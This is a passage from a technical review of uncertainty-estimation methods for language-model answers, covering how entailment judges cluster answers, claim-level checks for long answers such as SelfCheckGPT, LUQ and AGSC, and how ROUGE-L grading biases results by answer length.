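People who use a model through an online service can't compute any of these scores, because the company that runs it keeps the hidden states on its own servers. The company could use EigenScore or a probe internally, but customers couldn't check the result. They can compute discrete semantic entropy themselves, because it doesn't require hidden states.

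Joo and Cho suggest using vectors from another source when a model's own are unavailable. For example, a customer could run a closed model's answers through an open model and use the open model's hidden states. The calculation would work, but the original reason for preferring hidden states to sentence embeddings would no longer apply, because the vectors would come from a network that didn't write the answers.

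## Whether entailment checks recognise the same answer

Customers of a closed model can still compute discrete semantic entropy, but it depends entirely on the entailment judge, which can wrongly split answers that agree or merge answers that differ. If ten answers all say Paris and the judge puts one of them in its own cluster, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33, as if that answer had said London, and the model looks less certain than it is. If five answers say Paris and five say Rome, and the judge merges them, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0 and the disagreement is hidden. A single accuracy figure for the judge doesn't show which error is more common.

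### What the audits measured

Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 samples of answers from the 13-billion-parameter OPT model for each of two question sets, TriviaQA and CoQA. DeBERTa's classifications of which answers meant the same thing matched the labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (95.3% in the paper's appendix).

A judge that called every pair equivalent would also score well on CoQA. DeBERTa grouped ten answers to a CoQA question from the largest OPT model into about 1.36 clusters on average. If 64% of the questions had one cluster and the rest had two, between 80% and 93% of all pairs would share a cluster, depending on how evenly the two clusters divided the answers. A score of 95.5% improves on that baseline, but not dramatically. TriviaQA answers formed nearly three clusters on average, so the lower score there may be the better result. Kuhn and colleagues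 don't report how many of the labelled pairs were equivalent, which would give the actual baseline.

Errors on pairs also add up over a whole question, so a judge that is right about 95% of pairs can cluster the answers wrongly for far more than 5% of questions. Ten answers with one meaning need nine successful checks to end up in one cluster. If the judge wrongly rejected 4.5% of such pairs, independently of one another, all nine checks would succeed for only 66% of questions. At 7.3%, they would succeed for about half. The actual effect is probably smaller, because some of the errors are wrong merges and because the judge always gives the same verdict on the same two strings.

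In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) audited finished clusters of responses. They sampled ten responses from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 100 questions from Natural Questions and clustered them with a large version of DeBERTa. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 then checked whether each cluster contained only equivalent responses and whether different clusters had different meanings, and the researchers reviewed its annotations by hand. The clustering was 94% accurate, and most of the errors were refusals that DeBERTa had split into separate clusters.

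Claude graded DeBERTa's work in this audit, so the 94% describes an NLI model, not a language-model judge. It also isn't directly comparable with the earlier percentages. The design suggests that it counts questions rather than individual checks. If so, and if all the answers to each question had the same meaning, DeBERTa would need to get about 99.3% of the checks right to reach 94%. With only 100 questions, the margin of error is around five percentage points either way. The pipeline also converts numbers and dates to a standard form before clustering, which presumably prevents some errors DeBERTa would otherwise make.

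These audits used short, coherent answers. At a temperature of 1.5, many of OPT's answers to CoQA questions were nonsense. Kuhn and colleagues labelled another 100 of the judge's decisions at this temperature and found only 61% correct. It's hard to say what the right decision is for two meaningless strings, so the judge's accuracy partly depends on the model and sampling settings that produced the answers.

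### NLI models against language-model judges

Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check entailment between sentence-length answers but switched to DeBERTa for claims from biographies. They chose it because it gave a higher AUROC on their training examples, although its recall (the share of matching pairs it accepts) was slightly lower than that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

McCabe and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge with a person's decisions. GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 responses to each question in POTATO, their set of questions with several right answers, and one annotator sorted the responses by meaning. The researchers then clustered the same responses by several methods. The language-model judge was also GPT-4o-mini, since OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3.5. The NLI judge was a small DeBERTa model that saw the answers without the question. These are the scores for questions on which the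 annotator found more than one meaning:

| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DeBERTa | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, best of four fixed radii | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, automatic density method | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs on which the method and the annotator agree. The Fowlkes–Mallows index excludes pairs that both of them keep apart. It is the geometric mean of two fractions: the share of the method's matches that the annotator also made, and the share of the annotator's matches that the method also made. Normalised mutual information measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well one grouping predicts the other. The third row gives the embedding results for a radius of 0.05, which had the highest mutual information of the four radii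 the researchers tried.

The first three methods score about the same. Their pairwise agreement is about ten points below the accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues reported for CoQA, but this test is harder because the questions elicit different answers, which leaves fewer easy matches. The scores also come from finished clusters of 100 responses, so one response in the wrong cluster can make dozens of pairs wrong.

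The questions with only one meaning are more revealing, because every error on them is a wrong split. DeBERTa's pairwise agreement on these questions was 0.89 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.80, so they separated 11% and 20% of the pairs that the annotator had put together. Farquhar and colleagues found the opposite ranking for recall. The two studies used different models, questions and answer lengths, so neither result shows that one kind of judge is generally better at recognising paraphrases.

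There was also only one annotator, and GPT-4o-mini was sorting its own responses. McCabe and colleagues chose DeBERTa for their main experiments because it performed about as well and cost less, which matters when 100 responses with 100 different meanings would need 9,900 verdicts.

### When one answer adds a detail

Some failures come from the mutual entailment rule itself. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" in six runs and "Canberra, where parliament has met since 1927" in the other four. The shorter answer doesn't entail the longer one, so the rule produces two clusters and an entropy of 0.67, even though every run correctly named Canberra. If each of the ten runs added a different detail, the entropy would reach its maximum of 2.30.

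The BSkyB answers, "1 October 1998" and "1998", ended up in separate clusters for the same reason. A judge that sometimes overlooked the extra detail would produce more useful clusters here.

Farquhar and colleagues relaxed the rule for their biographies, partly to make up for DeBERTa's lower recall. Under the relaxed rule, two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Both "Canberra" answers then share a cluster, and so do the date and the year.

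The relaxed rule has a cost, because a vague answer can match two answers that contradict each other. "1998" matches "1 October 1998" and also "3 March 1998", but the two full dates don't match. Mutual entailment is transitive if the judge is perfect, while the relaxed rule isn't transitive even then. The clusters therefore depend on the order in which the three answers arrive, as they do when a judge makes mistakes under the strict rule:

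| First answer | Clusters | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "1 October 1998" | the October date with the year; the March date alone | 0.637 |
| "1998" | all three together | 0 |
| "3 March 1998" | the March date with the year; the October date alone | 0.637 |

The order of the other two answers makes no difference, so the same three answers indicate complete certainty in two of the six possible orders and substantial doubt in the other four. Kuhn and colleagues didn't report how often a different order would have changed their clusters.

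Checking every pair of answers, which the original algorithm often avoids, makes it possible to remove the effect of order. Merging all answers connected by a chain of matches always gives an entropy of 0 in this example, while letting an answer join a cluster only if it matches every member always gives 0.637. Averaging the original algorithm's entropy over all six orders gives 0.42. The method also determines whether a vague answer can connect two contradictory ones, and preventing this seems safer for detecting errors.

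A prompted language model offers another way to deal with added detail, because the prompt can change what counts as a match. Farquhar and colleagues asked their judge model whether one answer "semantically" entails the other. When marking answers against a reference, they instead asked whether the two mean the same within the context of the question. A similar prompt for clustering could have the model judge whether two answers resolve the question in the same way. This might group the two "Canberra" answers while keeping the two full dates apart, but the model would still have to decide whether "When?" calls for a day or only a year.

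### Numbers, dates and refusals

DeBERTa also makes mistakes that no sensible rule would require. Lamb and colleagues report that standard NLI models often fail to match "20" with "twenty", which splits one answer into two clusters. NLI models also struggle with different date formats and often accept nearby dates as the same, such as "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988". Merging such dates could hide that a model is guessing, since its guesses may well be close together.

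Converting the text before it reaches the judge fixes both cases. Lamb and colleagues write all numbers as digits and all dates in year, month, day order. A string comparison can then tell the two December dates apart.

Conversion doesn't determine how precise a date must be. When marking answers, Lamb and colleagues accept any date within the right year if the reference answer gives only a year, but they also require the month and day to match if the reference gives them. A program that clusters answers to a new question has no reference answer, so it has to take the required precision from the question or from a general convention.

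Wrongly splitting refusals into separate clusters can be useful. A model that can't answer may say "I am not sure" in one run and that it lacks the information in another. In the audit by Lamb and colleagues, DeBERTa often put such responses into separate clusters, which raises the entropy and marks the question as doubtful. A perfect entailment check would put ten refusals in one cluster, giving an entropy of 0, the same as for ten confident answers that agree. A test that counts refusals as wrong answers would therefore give the more accurate check a lower score.

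It makes more sense to deal with refusals before clustering. In their biography experiments, Farquhar and colleagues searched GPT-4's answers for the phrases "not available", "not provided", "unknown" and "unclear". They set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers to a question contained one of these phrases. The list won't catch every refusal, but it helps distinguish repeated refusals from repeated instances of the same answer.

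### How much the question helps

Putting the question in front of each answer gives DeBERTa input unlike its MNLI training pairs, which are ordinary sentences rather than questions followed by answers. When the question is long and the answers are short, the two texts are almost identical even if the answers conflict. The repeated question could plausibly bias the model towards or away from finding entailment, and a model that works with one way of joining question and answer may not work with another.

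Published comparisons provide little evidence of how much leaving out the question affects entailment checks. McCabe and colleagues describe one NLI judge that is given the question and one that isn't, but report scores only for the second. That judge did about as well as GPT-4o-mini, whose prompt included the question, so leaving it out didn't severely hurt performance. The result may not hold for one-word answers, because a full sentence usually repeats the relevant part of the question. Testing the same judge with and without the question, on both short and long answers, would take little effort.

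### Extracting the answer, or running it

Many of these problems disappear if the judge compares only the part of each response that answers the question. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, extract a short answer from each response before clustering. They use the spread of a small model's answers as a signal for when to pass a question to a larger model. Two extracted answers share a cluster if DeBERTa gives entailment a probability above 0.5 in both directions. This is slightly stricter than requiring entailment to be the most probable of the three labels, which it can be with a probability below 0.5.

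On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this signal detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. Pishehvar and colleagues acknowledge that their version is closer to counting matching answers than to full semantic entropy. That seems appropriate for maths problems, because once a program has extracted the final number and written it in digits, comparing strings gives the right result for nearly every pair. An NLI model can add little, and it may introduce the errors with numbers that Lamb and colleagues found.

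Extraction may also introduce errors, such as picking the wrong number from a long solution or cutting a qualification that changes the answer. It works only for questions with a short answer, which rules out a request to explain how vaccines work. Comparing explanations is a separate problem because they make many claims.

Computer code needs a different test. A program isn't a claim, so it's unclear what it would mean for one program to entail another. Two functions with different variable names and structure can return the same result for every input, while a one-symbol change, such as from "less than" to "less than or equal to", can make a correct program wrong. A model trained on MNLI, which contains English speech and writing, has little basis for telling these cases apart. If it treats programs that look similar as equivalent, it will merge correct and incorrect versions, and the entropy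 will be too low.

The obvious remedy is to run the programs on the same inputs and cluster those with the same outputs. Database queries can likewise be run on the same data and clustered by the rows they return. Having the same outputs is a transitive relation, so the order in which programs are compared doesn't change the clusters. The choice of inputs can change them, however. A function that doubles a number and one that squares it both return 0 for 0 and 4 for 2, so separating them takes a different input, such as 3. Code written by a model also needs to run in an isolated environment, in case it deletes files or never stops.

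### A test that would settle the choice of judge

Researchers often choose a judge by the AUROC of the resulting entropy, as Farquhar and colleagues did for their biographies. That is reasonable if detecting errors is the only aim, but it doesn't show whether the judge recognises the same answer. Some of a judge's mistakes, such as those on refusals, can raise the AUROC. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues found that semantic entropy seemed to predict the small model's errors well, but a rule that used only the number of digits and operations in the question did just as well. A good AUROC on such a set is therefore no evidence that the clusters are correct.

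The judge can also influence which answers count as right. Lamb and colleagues take up to four responses from the cluster in which the model has most confidence, and mark the model correct if any of them matches the reference. If the judge wrongly merges a right answer into a cluster of wrong ones, the model may be marked correct because of that answer. In a separate check on TriviaQA, word matching and mutual entailment gave the same responses the same mark 91% of the time. A small difference in AUROC between two judges could therefore come from how the researchers marked the answers.

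A better test would use a fixed set of sampled answers from several current models, including names, numbers, dates, refusals and answers with added detail. At least two people would independently decide whether each pair gives the same answer to the question, without seeing any judge's verdict. Each judge would run with and without the question and under both the strict and the relaxed rule, with exact matching of extracted answers as the baseline. The test would report wrong splits and wrong merges separately, along with the share of pairs that really match. Shuffling the answers would show how often the clusters depend on answer order.

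The collection would have to be much larger than those in the existing audits. To detect the difference between error rates of 5% and 7% four times out of five, researchers would need about 2,200 labelled pairs per judge. Giving all the judges the same pairs would reduce that number, but 300 would probably still be too few.

The most useful number would be the AUROC of semantic entropy computed from human clusters. McCabe and colleagues have human clusters for their POTATO responses but use them to score the judges, not to predict errors. If entropy from human clusters detected wrong answers much better than entropy from DeBERTa's clusters, a better judge would be worth using. If it did no better, DeBERTa would be good enough for this purpose, and improvements would have to come from elsewhere.

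## Whether long answers can be compared whole or only claim by claim

Even a perfect entailment judge would rarely find two long answers equivalent. Mutual entailment requires each answer to contain every claim in the other, and two biographies of the same person seldom include exactly the same facts. Suppose a model writes two sentences about an invented botanist: "Clara Holt was a Canadian botanist born in 1902. She discovered an orchid and taught at McGill." It also produces three further samples:

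1. "Born in 1902, Clara Holt was a Canadian botanist. She wrote a guide to alpine mosses."
2. "Clara Holt was a Canadian botanist who taught at McGill. She was born in 1911 and never married."
3. "Clara Holt was a Canadian botanist born in 1907. She taught at McGill for thirty years."

Each answer includes something the others leave out, so the algorithm makes four clusters and discrete semantic entropy is 1.39, the maximum for four answers. The entropy would be the same if all four answers gave 1902 as the birth year, even though they would then no longer conflict. The relaxed rule, which requires entailment in only one direction and no contradiction, also produces four clusters, because no answer entails any other.

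Longer texts make a match even less likely. In *LUQ*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted an average of 36 to 52 facts per biography across six models. If each of 52 facts in one biography had a 90% chance of appearing in another, independently of the rest, all 52 would appear in about one pair in 240. Entailment in both directions would occur in about one pair in 57,000.

Graded similarity has the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier methods give unexpectedly high similarity to all pairs of long answers. Scores that are always high, like scores that are always low, can't separate good answers from bad ones. In one example, the model Yi-34B-Chat described Jonathan Haagensen as a Danish actor in one sample and as a Brazilian one in two others, and each sample gave a different birth date. The earlier methods rated the model's uncertainty as low, just as they did for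 three largely consistent biographies of the actor Chadwick Boseman.

### Checking each sentence against a whole passage

A one-way check avoids the problem of omissions, because a passage can entail a sentence however much else it contains. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, take each sentence $r_i$ of a main answer and compare it with $N$ sampled passages $S^1,\dots,S^N$. A DeBERTa model treats the passage as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. Its raw scores for entailment and contradiction, $z_e$ and $z_c$, give a probability of contradiction, and the sentence's score is the average over all the passages:

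$$P(\text{contradict}\mid r_i,S^n)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}},\qquad \mathcal S(i)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}P(\text{contradict}\mid r_i,S^n)$$

With an ideal judge, the first sentence about Holt gets 0 against sample 1 and 1 against samples 2 and 3, so its score is 0.67. The second sentence is harder to score because none of the samples mentions an orchid. The right label is neutral each time, but the formula ignores the neutral probability and rescales the other two to sum to 1. If the judge gives 0.96 to neutral, 0.03 to contradiction and 0.01 to entailment, the score is 0.75. Swapping the last two probabilities changes it to 0.25.

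Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, mostly people, and compared each passage with 20 samples. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found 39.9% seriously wrong, 33.1% slightly wrong and 27.0% accurate. The first three columns below give the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises as a method finds more of the target sentences with fewer false alarms. Random scoring would give an area equal to the target sentences' share of all sentences. The third column covers only seriously wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. The last column gives the Pearson correlation between a method's scores and human scores for whole passages, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

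| Method | False sentences | True sentences | Serious errors | Whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.730 | 0.270 | 0.297 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 0.832 | 0.540 | 0.389 | 0.57 |
| Rarest word among the samples | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.410 | 0.65 |
| NLI contradiction | 0.925 | 0.661 | 0.452 | 0.74 |
| Prompted ChatGPT | 0.934 | 0.671 | 0.532 | 0.78 |

In the prompted version, ChatGPT judges whether each sampled passage supports the sentence. This version did best throughout, but it needs a language-model call for every sentence and sample. The NLI version came close except at detecting serious errors in partly correct passages, which is probably the more realistic task. Even the rarest-word method, which finds the word in a sentence that occurs least often in the samples, beat GPT-3's own probabilities. Many fabrications may be easy to spot in this set, where 73%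 of the sentences contain an error.

LUQ, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the same one-way check but gives every sampled answer a turn as the one under test. For $R$ answers, with $|r|$ sentences in answer $r$, the uncertainty is

$$U=1-\frac{1}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r\ne r'}\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{s\in r}P(\text{entail}\mid s,r').$$

LUQ uses entailment rather than contradiction because a passage that doesn't contradict a sentence may be irrelevant to it. But LUQ leaves out the neutral label, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and choosing entailment only reverses the scale. The main difference from SelfCheckGPT is that LUQ averages over all the answers.

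Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy with FActScore, an automated system that splits a text into facts and checks them against Wikipedia. On biographies by six models, LUQ's correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.60 to −0.85 (more negative is better) and was on average 0.04 stronger than SelfCheckGPT's. For the three open models, LUQ's correlation ranged from −0.72 to −0.78, compared with −0.51 to −0.59 for semantic entropy on whole answers.

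An average over a long answer can hide a single disagreement. One of the Boseman samples gives his birth year as 1976, and the other two give 1977. All three list his death as August 2020 at the age of 43, which fits only 1976. LUQ scored these samples as fairly certain, which is reasonable for the text as a whole but doesn't show a reader who needs the birth year that the samples disagree on it.

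### Splitting answers into claims

The first sentence about Holt has a score of 0.67 only because of the year. Splitting the biography into claims separates that year from her nationality and profession, which every sample confirms:

| Claim in the main answer | Samples that support it | Samples that contradict it | Samples that don't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt was Canadian | 3 | 0 | 0 |
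| She was a botanist | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| She was born in 1902 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| She discovered an orchid | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| She taught at McGill | 2 | 0 | 1 |

LUQ-Atomic, a variant of LUQ, has ChatGPT split the answers in this way before the entailment checks. This strengthened the correlation by 0.02 to 0.06 for all six models. Zhang and colleagues warn that the comparison may be unfair, because FActScore also used ChatGPT to split the text. LUQ-Pair, a second variant, keeps whole sentences but compares each one with single sentences from the other answers and uses the best match. It strengthened the correlation by 0.01 to 0.03 without using ChatGPT to split the text.

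The orchid claim remains unresolved, because a sample that omits it doesn't show how the model would answer if asked about it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ask the model about such claims directly. They rejected the simpler idea of regenerating each sentence from the text before it, because the new sentence might change the topic, for example from the person's profession to their family.

Their test set, FactualBio, consists of biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. GPT-4 split the biographies into 150 claims, and the researchers found 45 of them false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 gave three new short answers to each question. The method computes discrete semantic entropy over those three answers plus the original claim, then averages it over the six questions.

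If a question about Holt's birth year produced the answers 1902, 1911 and 1907, the original claim would be in the same cluster as the first answer, and the entropy would be 1.04. A question about her discovery could test the orchid claim. The entropy would be 0 if all three answers agreed on the orchid, and 1.39 if they each named a different discovery and none named the orchid.

This method had a higher AUROC than two baselines. In one, GPT-4 was asked whether each claim was likely to be true. In the other, a version of P(True), GPT-4 was also shown the new answers and was asked ten times. P(True) was slightly more accurate only when the 20% of claims that each method rated most doubtful were excluded. The test included only 45 false claims, so an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, and probably more because claims about the same person aren't independent.

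Farquhar and colleagues say the main source of error was the difficulty of writing well-targeted questions. The questions sometimes missed an obvious part of a claim, so the researchers ran the question-writing prompt twice for each claim.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, explain why very small claims are harder to check by turning them into questions and comparing the answers. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" gives only one of her professions, since she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. Answers to a question about her profession may therefore differ and all be right. Asking whether she was an actor avoids this problem but gives the answer away. Asking for all her professions works better, but writing that question requires the original sentence, which lists them together.

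Their experiments used five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on biographies and on a new set of science and geography topics. On the biographies, checking each claim against ten whole answers gave AUROC values of 0.72 to 0.79, while asking one question per claim gave only 0.62 to 0.65 on the same claims. FactualBio used larger claims and six questions for each, so this isn't a direct replication. But Farquhar and colleagues didn't compare their method with checks against whole passages, so their results don't show that the questions justify the extra work.

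Asking more questions or using a different score might help, but neither makes a badly targeted question useful. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) averages over five questions per claim in its tests, and the method in *IUQ* (2026) can use the token probabilities of the short answers.

### Splitting only the sentences that need it

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid most of the splitting in *AGSC* by using the neutral label that SelfCheckGPT and LUQ discard. They found that 40% to 70% of generated sentences were neutral towards the other answers. Some of these sentences are irrelevant remarks, and others mix supported and unsupported claims.

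AGSC averages each sentence's entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities over the other sampled answers. If entailment or contradiction has the highest average, it keeps the sentence whole. If neutral is highest, it splits the sentence into claims when the entailment and contradiction averages differ by more than 0.1, and otherwise skips it. It therefore always skips a sentence whose neutral average exceeds 0.9, because the other two averages add up to less than 0.1.

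In one of the paper's examples, AGSC skips an answer's closing remark that the film *Black Swan* is a layered exploration of perfection. Another sentence in that answer says that Darren Aronofsky directed the film and wrote it with Mark Heyman. A second answer lists Heyman among the writers but not Aronofsky, so AGSC splits the sentence into three claims, and only the claim that Aronofsky was a writer lacks support.

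With an ideal judge, AGSC keeps the first sentence about Holt whole and gives it an uncertainty of 0.67. It skips the second sentence, so it never examines the orchid claim or the McGill claim that two samples support. Skipping is risky because an invented detail may well appear in only one answer. Manakul and colleagues consider a statement probably false if it appears in no other sample. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated judge could make their method skip false content.

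The table shows the Pearson correlation with FActScore. LongFact is a set of questions on 38 topics, from which they used ten each.

| Model and question set | LUQ | LUQ-Atomic | AGSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, biographies | −0.548 | −0.572 | −0.708 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, biographies | −0.328 | −0.517 | −0.645 |
| Llama3-70B, biographies | −0.322 | −0.239 | −0.339 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, LongFact | −0.204 | −0.327 | −0.370 |
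| Qwen2.5-32B, LongFact | −0.175 | −0.255 | −0.291 |
| Llama3-70B, LongFact | −0.042 | −0.128 | −0.175 |

AGSC did better than both versions of LUQ in every row and took about 60% less time than LUQ-Atomic, mainly because it split only about a quarter as much text. The gains varied widely, and for Llama3-70B no method predicted accuracy well.

Part of the explanation for these gains doesn't hold up. AGSC also groups the text units by theme and gives larger themes more weight. Let $\gamma_{h,k}$ be the degree to which unit $h$ belongs to theme $k$, and $M_k$ the sum of these degrees over the main answer's $m$ units. The weight of a theme is $M_k/m$, and its uncertainty is an average in which the same $M_k$ is the divisor, so it cancels:

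$$\sum_k\frac{M_k}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{M_k}\sum_h\gamma_{h,k}U(h)=\frac1m\sum_h U(h)$$

Because each unit's degrees add up to 1, the last step gives the plain average, as if there were no themes. Yet Luo and colleagues report that removing the themes weakened the correlation for GPT-4.1-mini on LongFact from −0.370 to −0.204, so their code presumably does something that the published formulas don't describe. The evidence for selective splitting doesn't depend on this mismatch. Removing selective splitting weakened the same model's correlation on biographies from −0.708 to −0.512.

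### How many model calls each method needs

The table compares the computation each method needs for a hypothetical main answer with five sentences and 25 claims, roughly the size used in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues. It follows each method's published procedure, with ten further samples of the same size where the method needs them. It assumes that a single call splits an answer into claims and that AGSC splits one sentence into five claims.

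| Method | Long answers sampled | Other language-model calls | NLI checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment between whole answers | 10 | 0 | up to 110 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a prompt | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| LUQ | 10 | 0 | 550 |
| LUQ-Pair | 10 | 0 | 2,750 |
| LUQ-Atomic | 10 | 11 | 2,750 |
| Claims against whole answers | 10 | 1 | 250 |
| AGSC | 10 | 1 | 100 |
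| Six questions per claim | 0 | 501 | up to 1,800 |

The question method needs one call to split the answer, 50 to write questions and 450 to answer them. FactualBio's biographies were shorter, with about seven claims each, and needed about 144 calls apiece. These calls produce only a few words, but each prompt includes the biography up to that point. An NLI check takes much less compute than a call to a large model, so LUQ-Pair's 2,750 checks may still require less than 501 calls would. AGSC's count rises if a long passage has to be checked in several pieces.

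### Which unit predicts errors best

Scoring smaller units doesn't always predict accuracy better. Bouchard and colleagues averaged the scores within each biography and correlated the average with the biography's accuracy. The scores measure confidence, so a higher correlation is better. BERTScore measures the similarity of two texts by matching their tokens' vectors.

| What the method compares | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 4 |
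|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with whole answers, entailment | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Sentences with whole answers, entailment | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Answers to one question per claim, semantic entropy | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Whole answers, BERTScore | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Whole answers, semantic entropy | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

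Comparing answers claim by claim worked best, but BERTScore on whole answers did nearly as well for the two GPT models and beat sentence-by-sentence comparison for all five models. Comparing whole answers can therefore work for ranking them, although mutual entailment is a poor way to do it. On the science and geography topics, checking whole answers for contradictions worked best for GPT-4o-mini.

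A whole-answer score can't show which claim is wrong. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less certain half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

Mathematics may need a different unit of comparison. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency checks on GPT-4o's solutions to 998 competition problems. The checks caught wrong solutions but were poor at recognising correct ones. Two correct solutions can use different steps, so a step's absence from other samples is weak evidence that the step is wrong. Comparing only the extracted final answers avoids this problem, but matching answers don't show that the reasoning is sound.

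Whether to score sentences or claims is still disputed, partly because tests grade the two differently. A sentence with four correct claims and one wrong one counts as one error, but splitting it into claims gives four correct answers and one error. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of claims were correct but only 46% of sentences. AUROC values for sentences and claims are therefore not directly comparable.

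A fair experiment would test every method on the same labeled claims. People would split several hundred long answers from current models into claims and check each claim against reliable sources. A sentence's score would apply to every claim in it, and a whole answer's score to every claim in that answer. AUROC within each answer would show how well a method locates errors, and correlation across answers would show whether splitting helps a reader who only wants to know how far to trust the whole answer. All the methods should use the same amount of computation, since the computation for 501 calls could instead generate more samples.

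Evaluations should also report accuracy separately for claims that other samples support, contradict or never mention. AGSC skips unmentioned claims, which would be a mistake if they turned out to be false much more often than supported ones. If both kinds were about equally accurate, skipping the unmentioned claims would be reasonable, and SelfCheckGPT and LUQ would be adding noise by scoring them.

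## Whether the scores track meaning or answer length

Answer length also affects tests on short questions because of how researchers grade the answers. If the program that compares answers with a reference tends to mark long ones wrong, and the uncertainty score tends to rise with length, the score will look better at finding errors than it is.

### How word overlap fails correct answers

Many of the tests described so far mark answers by ROUGE-L, and Kuhn and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer that scores too low to pass. A model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813". The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of the answer's twelve words matches, so the score is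 the harmonic mean of 1 and 1/12, or 0.15.

Under ROUGE-L, an answer of $n$ words that contains a one-word reference scores $2/(n+1)$, so it passes only if it has five words or fewer. For a two-word reference, the limit is eleven words. ROUGE-L can also pass a wrong answer, since "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against "24 episodes".

A higher threshold penalises longer answers more heavily. At 0.7, even "It's Paris" is marked wrong when the reference answer is "Paris". This could explain why EigenScore's lead over word overlap between samples grew when Chen and colleagues raised the threshold, although EigenScore may simply be better at predicting exact answers.

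### When marking errors favour a score

Marking errors don't always distort a comparison. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish errors that are unrelated to the uncertainty score from errors that are correlated with it. Let $A$ be the true AUROC, $a$ the share of answers marked right that are really wrong, and $b$ the share marked wrong that are really right. If the errors are unrelated to the score, the expected result is

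$$A_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(1-a-b)(A-0.5).$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and a true AUROC of 0.70 is measured as 0.66. Both scores look worse than they are, but their order does not change.

Marking errors that correlate with answer length can change the ranking of the scores. Suppose a model gives ten correct answers, five short and five long, and the marker labels all the long ones wrong. A score that only counts words then gets an AUROC of 1, even though every answer is correct.

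Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four question sets, using seven ways of marking answers as correct or incorrect. Answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score when the marking used word overlap or sentence vectors, but came last when a language model did the marking. Four people labelled each of 450 answers, and the language-model markers agreed with them best. The best threshold for ROUGE-L varied between tasks and depended on how wordy the answers were, so changing the threshold isn't a general fix.

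Counting only the share of the reference answer that appears in the model's answer removes the penalty on extra words, but a model could then be marked correct for listing several candidates. Santilli and colleagues acknowledge that marking with a language model has a weakness too, because if the same model also helps to compute the uncertainty score, its mistakes can affect both and make the uncertainty score look better than it is.

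### The same scores under two markers

Janiak and colleagues compared semantic entropy and EigenScore using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD, with roughly 3,600 to 4,200 questions from each dataset. For every question they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and a main answer at temperature 0.1. They marked the main answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini, and counted refusals as wrong.

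The prompt told the models to answer as briefly as possible, but they often didn't. GPT-4o-mini marked 39.0% of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions as correct, while ROUGE-L marked 7.8% as correct, so ROUGE-L rejected at least four-fifths of the answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted.

Three people then independently labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions. Both markers caught 96% of the answers these annotators considered wrong. But when ROUGE-L marked an answer wrong, the annotators agreed only 40% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two markers disagreed, so these figures overstate how often either marker errs on ordinary answers. ROUGE-L had done well in Kuhn and colleagues' hand checks of OPT's much shorter answers.

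The table gives AUROC values averaged over the three question sets, for prompts without example answers:

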